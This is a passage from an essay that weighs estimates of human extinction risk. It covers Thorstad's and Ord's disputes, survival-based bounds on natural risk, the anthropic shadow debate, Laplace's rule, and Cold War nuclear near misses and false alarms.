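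Pinker also thinks that false alarms can themselves be dangerous. He mentions the 2003 invasion of Iraq and American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The gap did not exist, but fear of it helped to drive the nuclear arms race. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that critics of research on extinction similarly fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule.

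Economists have made a more formal version of the argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth is likely, in the long run, to make society richer and better able to devote resources to its safety. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts their view with that of Ware, who sees capitalism and the pursuit of growth as driving many of the crises that threaten humanity.

Pinker's evidence comes mostly from accidents that happen often and kill relatively few people at a time. After a plane crash, investigators study the wreckage and engineers change the next aircraft. This method works only if people survive to learn from the accident and try again. If ordinary accidents became 95% rarer while the yearly chance of extinction rose tenfold, accident statistics would show the world getting safer every year until extinction occurred.

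Pinker's argument still has some force, because some dangerous technologies do give people a chance to learn. Laboratories can have small leaks before a large one, and AI systems can fail in minor ways before they fail catastrophically. A particle accelerator that destroyed the Earth would give no such warning. How far the record Pinker cites applies to a new technology therefore depends on whether its worst failure is likely to come after smaller ones of the same kind.

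### It would be a strange coincidence to live now

Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". The philosopher William MacAskill doubts this, and in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2022) he argues that people should start by assuming that their own time is not special. If humanity lasts for the billion years Parfit had in mind, there will be ten million centuries, and only one can be the most influential. With no other information, the chance that it is this one would be 1 in 10 million. Raising that to an even chance would require evidence that is ten million times more likely to appear if this century is the hinge than if it isn't.

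MacAskill also argues that the most influential time may lie ahead. People today know far more than their ancestors did about how to affect the future, and their descendants will probably know more still.

In a reply to MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen criticises both arguments and finds MacAskill's definition of an influential time ambiguous. There are also reasons to doubt that every century starts with an equal chance. An early generation can make choices that bind all later ones, but later generations cannot bind earlier ones. If we knew only that humanity had lived through about 3,000 centuries without a decisive event, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, would give about a 1 in 3,000 chance of one in the next century. That is small, but more than 3,000 times larger than 1 in 10 million.

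Economic growth gives a more concrete reason to think the present is unusual. At 2% a year, slower than the world economy has usually grown in recent decades, output would multiply by about 10^86 in 10,000 years, but there are only about 10^67 atoms within 10,000 light years of Earth. MacAskill makes this point himself in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Growth like this began roughly two centuries ago and can't last for more than a tiny part of a billion-year history. If it lasts for at most a hundred centuries, and the hinge falls within that period, the chance that the hinge is this century is at least 1 in 100. The second condition is a big assumption, because fast growth shows that a lot is changing but not that the changes are decisive.

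Influence is different from danger. MacAskill measures a time's influence roughly by how much more good a person can do by using resources then than by saving them for later. A century that faced an unstoppable disaster would be extremely dangerous but have little influence, because nobody could do much about the outcome. A peaceful century in which people wrote the constitution of a permanent world government would have great influence and might have little risk of extinction. And if every century carried a 20% risk, this one would be very dangerous, but no more so than any other.

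MacAskill's calculation counts against the claim that this is the most important century, and to some extent against the claim that we are living through a brief time of perils. But it is a poor argument that existential risk over the next hundred years is low, because the figure of ten million centuries already assumes that humanity survives that long.

### The largest risks have the thinnest evidence

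Thorstad's blog series "Exaggerating the risks" looks at published estimates individually. His pattern of argument goes roughly like this:

1. Take a risk that people have called existential and ask exactly how it would kill everyone.
2. Check each proposed route against the best research. If none of them holds up, lower the estimate.
3. Notice that concern then moves to risks that are harder to study.
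4. Lower those estimates too, unless someone provides evidence for them.

He calls the movement in the third step "regression to the inscrutable".

Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022) reports. He drew partly on unpublished research by John Halstead, a former colleague who later wrote a book-length study of the subject. According to the *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, Halstead put the indirect risk, for example through war, at about 1 in 100,000 and found it hard to get his estimate above 1 in 1,000.

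His figure is low partly because expected warming has fallen. *Climate change and longtermism new book length report* explains that current policies once seemed likely to lead to 4°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures, but the most likely figure is now around 2.7°C, with about a 5% chance of 4°C. The estimate fell partly because of lower emissions and partly because of better knowledge of how strongly the climate responds to them.

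Thorstad worries about severe climate damage but thinks that even the worst cases are very unlikely to cause extinction, and that Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is much too high. Their views aren't fully comparable, because Thorstad usually writes about extinction alone, while Ord's estimate also covers a collapse with no recovery. One reader of the series complained that it mostly compared one effective altruist's report with another's and paid too little attention to climate researchers outside the movement.

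Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Stopped Being a Climate Catastrophist* describes a similar shift in climate politics. It claims that most estimates of worst-case warming by 2100 are now 3°C or less, and that many scientists and campaigners responded by finding other reasons to expect catastrophe. But this is an advocate's account, and it is more optimistic than Halstead's estimate of a 5% chance of 4°C.

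There are several reasons to be less confident than Halstead:

- Kemp and colleagues, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes, call the worst outcomes "dangerously unexplored". One climate model found that very high carbon dioxide levels could break up low clouds and add another 8°C, though its makers stressed the uncertainty.
- Crossing one threshold in the climate may trigger others like falling dominoes. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* warns that even 1.5°C of warming would probably activate several of these tipping points.
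- Each degree may do more harm than scientists used to think. A commenter on *The precipice revisited* noted that the UN's climate panel had moved several kinds of serious harm to lower temperatures, which could cancel some of the good news about warming. The same commenter advised some scepticism about the panel's chart.
- Economic models usually omit war and mass migration. *The most important climate change uncertainty* argues that such models can't tell us how likely a collapse is, but adds that this is no reason to think one is very likely.

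These points make 1 in 100,000 look too precise, but none of them shows how climate change would kill everyone. Thorstad's case against a high estimate of this risk is fairly convincing.

Removing climate change from Ord's total would barely lower it, though. Climate change contributes about 0.1 percentage points of his one in six (16.7%), while AI contributes 10. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* quotes Ord calling the case for AI risk the most speculative case for a major risk in his book. Thorstad's argument therefore has to hold for risks that nobody can study as thoroughly as climate change.

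Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance of extinction this century from climate change and another 10% from AI, about 19% in all, and then learns that climate change can't cause extinction. Keeping the total at 19% would mean nearly doubling the AI estimate, which makes no sense without separate evidence that extinction is likely. If the AI estimate stays the same, the total falls to 10%. Thorstad would also lower the AI estimate, because earlier claims of the same kind have failed.

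That last step is reasonable if the same people reached both figures in the same way. But it has less force against Ord, who never thought climate change was a large existential risk. His low figure for climate suggests he can lower an estimate when the evidence points that way. Pierson also objected more generally that any existential risk must lie mostly in areas where nobody can yet show it to be low, so the concentration of worry there is not by itself a sign of bad reasoning. Thorstad agreed, but said he still saw no reason to think the total was high.

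He thinks a forecast combines some signal of the truth with random noise and the shared biases of the forecaster's community. When a subject is very hard to predict, noise and bias can outweigh the signal, and other people should then largely ignore the forecast. He has also asked effective altruists for a detailed account of how an engineered pandemic could kill everyone, and they told him that publishing one would be dangerous. He asked one senior figure why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no reply. Effective altruists may be right about the danger of publishing, but they can't persuade other people with an argument they keep secret.

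Thorstad often says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Pierson objected that someone in 1750 who predicted Moon landings and the end of smallpox would have sounded absurd and had little evidence. Pierson granted that there were probably thousands of false extraordinary predictions for each true one, but thought it important to look for the true ones. Thorstad answered that true ones are hard to recognise, and that people often mistake false ones for them. He says that when he discusses these subjects with effective altruists, both sides usually agree within an hour that there isn't much evidence, but disagree about what to believe without it. He finds the idea of robots killing everyone crazy, they find it plausible, and neither side has much to add.

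When pressed for a number, he has suggested a figure a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's. That would be around 1 in 600. If that were the chance of everyone dying this century, the expected death toll would still be about 13 million. A sceptic who accepts this estimate can think Ord is wildly wrong and still support a good deal of spending on safety.

### If one of the technologies proved dangerous

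If biologists showed that a small laboratory could make an organism capable of killing everyone, Thorstad would have to raise his low estimate of the total risk. He could still demand the same kind of evidence for AI and particle physics, since the discovery would have met that demand for biology.

The argument that extinction is hard to cause would fail for that organism but still hold for other threats. If the organism could kill only a few billion people, the argument would hold for it too. Pinker's argument would still be good advice, since a rich and well-informed society would have the best chance of building defences, but it would no longer be a reason to expect safety. MacAskill's doubts about the hinge of history could still be right, because the discovery might make this century dangerous without making it the most influential. The record of failed alarms would be irrelevant to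 this case, because it is useful for judging warnings that nobody can check, and biologists would have checked this one.

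## What human survival shows about natural risk

The first premise in the case for danger is that natural risk is low. This is easier to check than the other four premises because humanity has a long record of survival. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord says that natural risk can't be as high as 1% per century, because humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries. At that level of risk, the chance of surviving so long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 540 million.

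The record of human survival covers every natural hazard our ancestors faced, including those nobody has discovered. Adding up the risks from known hazards would be less reliable, because the list might be incomplete. *Summary of The Precipice* points out that scientists learned only in the 1960s that a large asteroid may have hit the Earth.

### How the bounds follow

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, made this argument exact. They assumed that humans have always had the same yearly chance *m* of dying out from natural causes. Fossils suggest that a constant rate is a good approximation for many groups of species. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then

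e^(−*mt*)

This is the first section's formula for the probability of surviving a century, rewritten for very small yearly risks. Nobody knows *m*, but a high value would make such a long record of survival very improbable. We can set an upper bound on *m* by choosing a probability threshold and ruling out values that make this record less likely than that.

Suppose the cut-off is 10%, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for 200,000 years. The highest acceptable rate is the one that would have given humanity a 10% chance of lasting this long:

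e^(−200,000*m*) = 0.1

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 200,000*m* = 2.30, so *m* is 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. With a stricter cut-off of one in a million, 2.30 becomes 13.8 and the bound becomes about 1 in 14,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues repeated the calculation for longer survival records. Fossils from Morocco may push the origin of *Homo sapiens* back to 315,000 years ago. The split from the Neanderthals came earlier, and the genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old.

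| Record of survival | Yearly risk probably below (10% cut-off) | Same bound per century | Yearly risk almost certainly below (one-in-a-million cut-off) | Same bound per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.4% |
| 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 | 0.04% | 1 in 43,000 | 0.2% |
| 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.07% |

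The 10% cut-off means that humanity would have had only a 10% chance of surviving this long if the risk were at the bound. This differs from a 10% probability that the risk is higher. The two figures agree if every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, but someone who was already convinced that nature was very deadly could reasonably end up with a higher estimate. The one-in-a-million cut-off leaves much less room for that.

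According to the same summary, Ord is extremely confident in *The Precipice* that natural risk is below 0.34% per century, and his best guess is that it is below 0.05%. At 0.34% per century, humanity would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting 2,000 centuries. A risk of 0.05% per century means one extinction every 2,000 centuries on average.

The bound of 1 in 870,000 is less reliable than the others because it is based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, which is weaker evidence about the safety of any one species. The genus has survived for 2 million years, but *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and other species within it went extinct. On the other hand, *Homo sapiens* is now far more numerous and widespread than those species ever were.

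### The anthropic shadow

One worry about this method is that anyone who looks at the record is bound to find that humanity survived. If humans had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to do the calculation. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that it makes the worst natural disasters look rarer than they are.

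Their example uses an eruption like that of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an eruption in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Now imagine 2,000 planets like the Earth. After a million years, 1,000 planets have had no eruption. The other 1,000 have had one, and people are still alive on 100 of them. That leaves 1,100 planets with people, of which only one in eleven has had an eruption. If the survivors took that frequency as the true chance, they would estimate 9% instead of 50%, too low by a factor of 5.5.

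The deadlier a type of event is, the larger the error in estimating its risk from history. If nobody survives that type of event, no surviving planet will have one in its past, whatever the true risk. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the risk from events that would certainly kill everyone. They called the part of history that no survivor could observe the "anthropic shadow". For example, nobody could discover that an asteroid 100 km across had hit the Earth in the last million years.

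They thought the bias would be smaller for dangers that people can study elsewhere. Astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes and watch stars explode in other galaxies. Estimates for supervolcanoes depend much more on the Earth's own rocks. (Tegmark and Bostrom had already tried to get round the bias for cosmic disasters by using the ages of planets.)

### How long observers take to appear

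Snyder-Beattie and colleagues wanted to know how much this bias could change their bounds. Humans could date fossils and estimate extinction rates only after developments such as language, writing and science. If those developments always take a long time, every species that studies its own history will find that it has survived for a long time.

The paper therefore considers only species that become observers before they die out, and asks how probable a 200,000-year record would be among them. It tries four models of how observers appear:

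- by a single chance event with the same probability every year, such as a mutation that makes language possible
- by a single chance event that becomes more probable over time, perhaps because populations grow
- by several chance events that have to happen in order
- after a fixed wait, with no chance involved

In the first model, let *r* be the yearly rate at which observers appear. The probability of a record of at least *t* years becomes

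(1 + *m*/*r*) e^(−*mt*) − (*m*/*r*) e^(−(*m*+*r*)*t*)

If *r* is large, observers appear almost at once and the formula reduces to e^(−*mt*), so there is no bias. The bias is greatest when *r* is close to zero, where the formula approaches

(1 + *mt*) e^(−*mt*)

With the 10% cut-off, *mt* rises from 2.30 to 3.89, and the bound weakens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000. With the one-in-a-million cut-off, *mt* rises only from 13.8 to 16.7, and the bound weakens from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The new bounds are equivalent to 0.19% and 0.83% per century. Even in the worst case, the bounds change by less than a factor of two.

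The effect is small even though observers could take billions of years to appear on average, because if extinction is frequent, only species that produce observers unusually early ever have any. Suppose observers take a million years to appear on average and extinction takes a thousand. The few species that produce observers typically do so after about a thousand years. Those observers would see that their species had survived only a short time, so a survival record of 200,000 years is still strong evidence against frequent extinction.

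The second and third models allow a larger bias, because they can make an early start very improbable. With only two steps, observers in the same dangerous world would still typically find a record of about 2,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that it would take 16 steps for a record of about 200,000 years to be typical when the yearly risk is 1 in 14,000. With 16 steps, observers would have less than a one in a trillion chance of appearing within 10,000 years.

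The fixed wait can weaken the inference or make it impossible. If observers always need 190,000 years, only the remaining 10,000 years of the record count, and the bound at the 10% cut-off becomes 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% per century. If the wait is the full 200,000 years, every observer would find at least that record, so survival gives no evidence about *m*.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed wait implausible. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. (The paper prints 1 in 200 million.) Anyone who uses the fixed wait to defend such a high risk must believe that humans survived despite those odds, and that observers had an even smaller chance of appearing early. But some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour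 became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so its timing seems to have varied a good deal.

That evidence is suggestive at best, since art and good tools are far from science. Farming, which came before every scientific society, began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. This similar timing looks more like a shared delay than separate accidents. Still, the inference fails only if the delay was almost exactly the same in every possible history, and rough similarity between regions doesn't show that.

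### Whether the shadow exists at all

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks none of these corrections was needed. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he argues that people should judge a risk by the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had other evidence.

In a thought experiment, a coin toss decides which of two surgeons operates on a patient. With one surgeon, 99% of patients die, and with the other, 1% do. A patient who wakes up should be 99% sure that the better surgeon operated, even though the patient could not have observed a fatal outcome.

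Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies the Earth's history. She would still be there if a volcano had killed everyone on Earth, so no selection effect distorts her evidence, and she can take humanity's long survival as a sign that such eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows everything about its history that Jill does. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas argues that this knowledge is not evidence about volcanoes, so they should reach the same estimate of the risk.

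To see what is wrong with the factor of 5.5, suppose Jack finds one eruption in eleven periods of a million years. He wants to compare a true chance of 1 in 2 per period with one of 1 in 11. He knows that each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone.

- If he takes survival for granted, the record fits 1 in 2 better, by a factor of about 3.9. This is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues.
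- But survival is evidence too. The chance of surviving all eleven periods is about 39% if the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 11, and only 0.14% if it is 1 in 2. That favours 1 in 11 by a factor of about 280.

Taken together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by a factor of about 72, the same factor as if no eruption could kill anyone. The error comes from accounting for the bias in the record but leaving out the evidence that survival provides about the risk.

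Thomas finds the same mistake in the 2019 paper. Its models take it as given that humans became observers before dying out, and only then use the length of the record as evidence. But becoming observers after a long wait is itself evidence that extinction is rare. We know that humans have survived for 200,000 years and that they became observers within that time. The probability of both is e^(−*mt*) multiplied by the chance that a surviving species would have produced observers by now. That chance does not depend on *m*, so it does not affect which values of *m* the evidence favours, and the original bounds hold even if the wait is fixed.

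This seems right to me­thodologically cautious readers only if they accept one further assumption, which Thomas expects to be controversial.

Some theories of how people should reason about their own place in the world imply that learning who you are changes the odds of any event that affects how many people ever live, such as extinction. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chances, like that of a coin toss, should be possible without first needing one of these theories.

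A defender of the anthropic shadow could also suppose that life has arisen on a vast number of planets. Some observers would then see a long record of survival no matter how dangerous planets were. But this helps the argument only if people should reason as though they had been picked at random from all observers who have reached the same stage of history. It is hard to say why they should, or even what counts as the same stage on another planet.

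Thomas's argument is persuasive, but the bounds don't depend much on it. If the argument is wrong, the bounds weaken by less than a factor of two in the first model. They weaken by much more only if observers were almost certain to appear late.

### Checks against other evidence

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their bounds with four other kinds of evidence. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. Other estimates are much lower. All of them are well below the bound of 1 in 87,000, but the highest exceeds the bound of 1 in 870,000, which is another reason to treat that bound with caution.

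Other human species lasted a long time too. *Homo erectus* survived for over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* for about 700,000. The median survival time for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct close relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant rate, those medians imply yearly extinction risks of roughly 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Our own ancestors probably drove some of these species to extinction, so not all of that risk was natural.

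The third check is how often large natural disasters happen.

| Event | Average interval in the 2019 paper |
|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
| Eruption of over 1,000 cubic km | 1.1 million years (older estimate) or 17,000 years (newer estimate) |
| Flood basalt, a vast and prolonged outpouring of lava | 32 million years |
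| Supernova | 100 million years |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |

Only the newer estimate for eruptions, once in 17,000 years, seems to conflict with the figure of once in 87,000, but it also means that *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen of them. If each had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all twelve would be about 1 in 4,000, so eruptions of this size are evidently less deadly than that.

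Evidence suggests that Toba, the worst eruption of the past 2 million years, did not cut the human population to about 1,000, although Ćirković and colleagues had earlier thought it might have. People in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most species of great ape show no sign of a collapse in numbers at the time. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction.

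Asteroids are less of a threat over the next hundred years than their long-run average suggests. For asteroids at least 1 km across, the average chance of an impact is 1 in 5,000 per century. But astronomers have now tracked about 95% of them, and ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance of an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000.

The last check is the rate of mass extinctions. There have been five major ones in the past 541 million years, or 18 counting smaller ones. Even the higher count is only about one every 30 million years, a rate far below any of the bounds.

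The selection effect could still distort some of these checks. A disaster that sterilised the planet would have left no mammals and nobody to study the rocks, so we could never find evidence of one in the Earth's geological record. The checks work better for disasters that would kill all humans but spare many other species, because those would leave traces that somebody could find.

### Where the bound stops

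The bounds cover only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Strictly, they limit the average risk over the whole period, so a recent increase would barely show. If the risk had jumped to 1% per century five centuries ago, humanity would still have had a 95% chance of surviving to today. For a danger that began in 1945, the record is 81 years long, so the same method with the 10% cut-off excludes only yearly risks above about 1 in 35.

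Some natural risks may have grown because of modern life. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out where it began, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions Seth Baum's warning that the 2019 estimate leaves out how such threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that these cases fall outside their bounds. Even so, by their bounds, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, or by at least 870 if the tightest bound is right.

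The survival record is also much weaker evidence about a permanent collapse of civilisation, because civilisation didn't exist for most of the past 200,000 years. Ord's estimate of natural existential risk, which AlterNet reports as 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years, covers collapse as well as extinction, so it can't come from the survival record alone.

Ord's total of 1 in 6 for the next hundred years is about 150 times the bound of 0.11% per century and about 1,500 times the bound of 0.011%. These ratios only restate his estimate in different units, so they are not additional evidence that the present is unusually dangerous. Anyone who doubts the 1 in 6 has the same reason to doubt the ratios. The ratios are also imprecise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that his numbers are meant only to give "the right order of magnitude".

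Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They admit that this part of their case relies far more on speculation, and one of their main examples is a guess about the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

The bounds are more useful for showing how small a human-made risk could outweigh the natural one. Thorstad's suggested total of around 1 in 600 for this century is about 1.5 times the first bound and 15 times the second, so someone who accepts that figure could still agree that humanity faces more danger now than its ancestors did. But if human-made risk were only 1 in 100,000 per century, nature could easily be the larger threat, and the survival record would be the same.

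## What history shows about human-made catastrophe

Humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for at least 200,000 years, and that long record puts a low upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Human-made risks have no comparable record; nuclear weapons, for example, have existed for only 81 years. Humans have never caused their own extinction, so any base rate has to be estimated from zero cases or from smaller disasters of other kinds.

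### What 81 clean years exclude

Suppose the chance of human-made extinction has been the same, *p*, in every year since the first atomic bomb. The chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 is then (1 − *p*)^81. To find the highest value of *p* that the record allows at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^81 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) = 0.036

The 81 years without an extinction rule out only yearly risks above about 3.6%. A yearly risk of 3.6% adds up to about 97% over a century, so this record is consistent with almost any estimate of the risk per century.

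The record does little to settle a dispute between smaller numbers either. If Ord's one in six per century had applied since 1945, humanity would have had an 86% chance of reaching 2026. With Thorstad's 1 in 600, the chance would have been 99.9%. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two figures should now favour Thorstad's by about 54 to 46. Excluding one in six at 95% confidence would take more than 1,600 clean years. (Ord's estimate is for the next hundred years. If he thinks the past 81 were safer than that, they count against him even less.)

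### Counting inventions instead of years

Bostrom's urn suggests a different count. Say that people have drawn *n* inventions and none was a black ball. The true share of black balls, *q*, is unknown. Laplace's rule begins by treating every value of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given *q*, the chance of *n* harmless draws in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so a clean record makes the low values more credible. Averaging over all of them gives the chance that the next *m* draws will be harmless too:

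∫(1 − *q*)^(*n*+*m*) d*q* ÷ ∫(1 − *q*)^*n* d*q* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 harmless inventions, the chance that the next 1,000 are all harmless is 1,001/2,001, or almost exactly a half. The chance that at least one of them is fatal is therefore also about a half, although the chance that the very next one is fatal is only 1 in 1,002.

This result has little to do with technology. Under this rule, any record without a failure has about even odds of doubling in length. After 1,000 sunrises, for example, the rule would give about even odds that the sun rises on each of the next 1,000 days.

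The rule's main weakness is its starting assumption. The rule would have given the first invention a 50% chance of destroying civilisation, which nobody believes. Other starting assumptions lead to very different answers from the same record.

| Belief before the first draw | Chance of a fatal draw in the next 1,000, after 1,000 harmless ones |
|---|---|
| Every share of black balls is equally likely | 50% |
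| About 1 ball in 1,000 is black | 33% |
| About 1 ball in a million is black | 0.1% |
| 50% chance of no black balls, otherwise every share is equally likely | 0.05% |

(The second and third rows use beta distributions, the family to which Laplace's assumption belongs, with those averages.)

The last row matters most for Bostrom's argument. Laplace's assumption gives zero probability to an urn with no black balls. It therefore already includes the vulnerable world hypothesis, so using the even odds as evidence for that hypothesis is circular.

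The rule also treats all inventions as alike, counting the spinning wheel the same as gene synthesis. Most past inventions could not have killed everyone, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about those that could. If only ten of the thousand had that power, the rule gives a 48% chance that at least one of the next ten such inventions will kill everyone. That estimate is too pessimistic, because people can foresee some dangers and choose not to pursue those inventions.

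Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* classes nuclear weapons as a "grey ball", a technology that does harm without destroying civilization. A nuclear war could still change that classification, so even the count of technologies that haven't proved catastrophic is provisional.

Finally, nobody could have recorded a fatal draw, so this record has the same possible selection problem as the record of natural disasters. If Thomas is right, surviving 1,000 draws is still evidence that black balls are rare. Someone who disagrees and takes survival for granted should keep their starting belief, which in Laplace's case implies a 99.9% chance of disaster in the next 1,000 draws. The problem applies only to fatal draws. A technology that killed a billion people would have left many witnesses, so the absence of any such event is ordinary evidence.

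The choice of reference class can change the answer as much as the starting belief does. Here is Laplace's rule again, this time counting years:

| Start of the count | Clean years | Chance of extinction in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.03% |
| First farming | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Industrial revolution | 250 | 28% |
| First atomic bomb | 81 | 55% |

All four rows are about humans, who have never gone extinct. Choosing between the rows requires a judgement about when technology created the relevant danger, and our survival so far can't settle that. The 55% figure assumes that the first year of the nuclear age had a 50% chance of ending in extinction, so it is not a forecast.

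### Kennedy's odds

A third calculation starts with an event that people have some experience of and multiplies its probability by the chance that it would kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do this for the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US-Soviet confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was between one in three and one in two. If 0.1% of such wars would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000.

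Even the lower figure is more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk (1 in 14,000 a year) and more than 250 times their tightest (1 in 870,000). They call the loosest bound "most conservative", which is easy to misread as the strictest.

The result depends heavily on the 0.1% chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction, for which the paper gives no evidence. At Kennedy's lower odds of war, the risk in 1962 would match the loosest bound if 1 in 4,700 nuclear wars caused extinction, and the tightest if 1 in 290,000 did. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's bleakest model of a nuclear war, about 3 billion people survive, so a figure well below 0.1% is entirely possible. If it were 1 in 100,000, the risk in 1962 would have been 1 in 300,000 at the same odds of war, far below the loosest bound. Nobody knows how to measure this figure, because it depends on what would happen to the last survivors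 of a war that has never taken place.

Kennedy's odds are also shaky. He gave them after the crisis, and they reached the public through his associates. His adviser Theodore Sorensen recorded them as the chance that the Soviets would go all the way to war, which is not quite the same as nuclear war. And 1962 was probably the most dangerous year of the Cold War. If all the danger since 1945 had fallen in that year, the average over 81 years would be about 1 in 240,000 a year.

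The calculation is therefore more useful as an illustration than as an estimate. It shows that if nuclear war was a real possibility, even a small chance of extinction per war would make nuclear weapons a greater extinction risk than all natural hazards combined. The evidence that nuclear war was a real possibility comes mostly from the near misses.

### The near misses

When Kennedy was judging the odds, he did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force one of them, B-59, to the surface. Washington had warned Moscow that it would do this, but nobody had told the submarine commanders. According to *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, was out of radio contact, thought war might already have started and wanted to fire. Three officers had to agree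 to fire, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders from Moscow.

Much of this story comes from another officer on board, whose recollections were published forty years later. Lewis and colleagues also include a case that shows how hard it is to judge intentions from actions. The captain of B-130, another submarine in the group, ordered his crew to get the torpedoes ready mainly for show, because he worried that the political officer would report him for being reluctant.

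On the day B-59 surfaced, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory near Alaska. The American fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and each pilot was physically able to fire one by himself.

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are much better documented. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call saying that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he found it "chilling" and wondered how to spend the four or five minutes he had left.

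Five weeks later, on 9 November, a software test put a simulated Soviet attack on the live warning display at NORAD, the command that watches for missiles heading to North America. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the error to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at other command centres saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. They judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. No nuclear-armed aircraft moved, but ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard.

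The accounts don't all agree. According to a National Security Archive summary of the documents, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. This is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. In the most famous version, which Robert Gates heard from Brzezinski and published in a memoir, Brzezinski was one minute from waking Carter to discuss retaliation for 2,200 missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates that call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

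Something certainly went wrong on that June night. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs it minute by minute:

- At 2:25 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming missiles, then 200.
- Two minutes later its duty controller ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- At 2:28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything.
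- At 2:49, when every command post already believed the data were wrong, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alarm to a higher level. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific.
- The last alert ended at 2:58.

A chip worth less than 50 cents had been replacing zeros with 2s in a message that NORAD sent constantly to test its lines. The same error came back three days later, and the crews started their engines again.

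### Luck or working safeguards

There is good evidence for what Brown told Carter in 1979, that "the systems worked as designed". In 1979 the false attack appeared on NORAD's own display as well as on others, and in June 1980 it appeared only at the command centres that received NORAD's messages. Both times, officers could compare it with direct readings from satellites and radars, which showed no attack, so one faulty component was not enough to mislead everyone.

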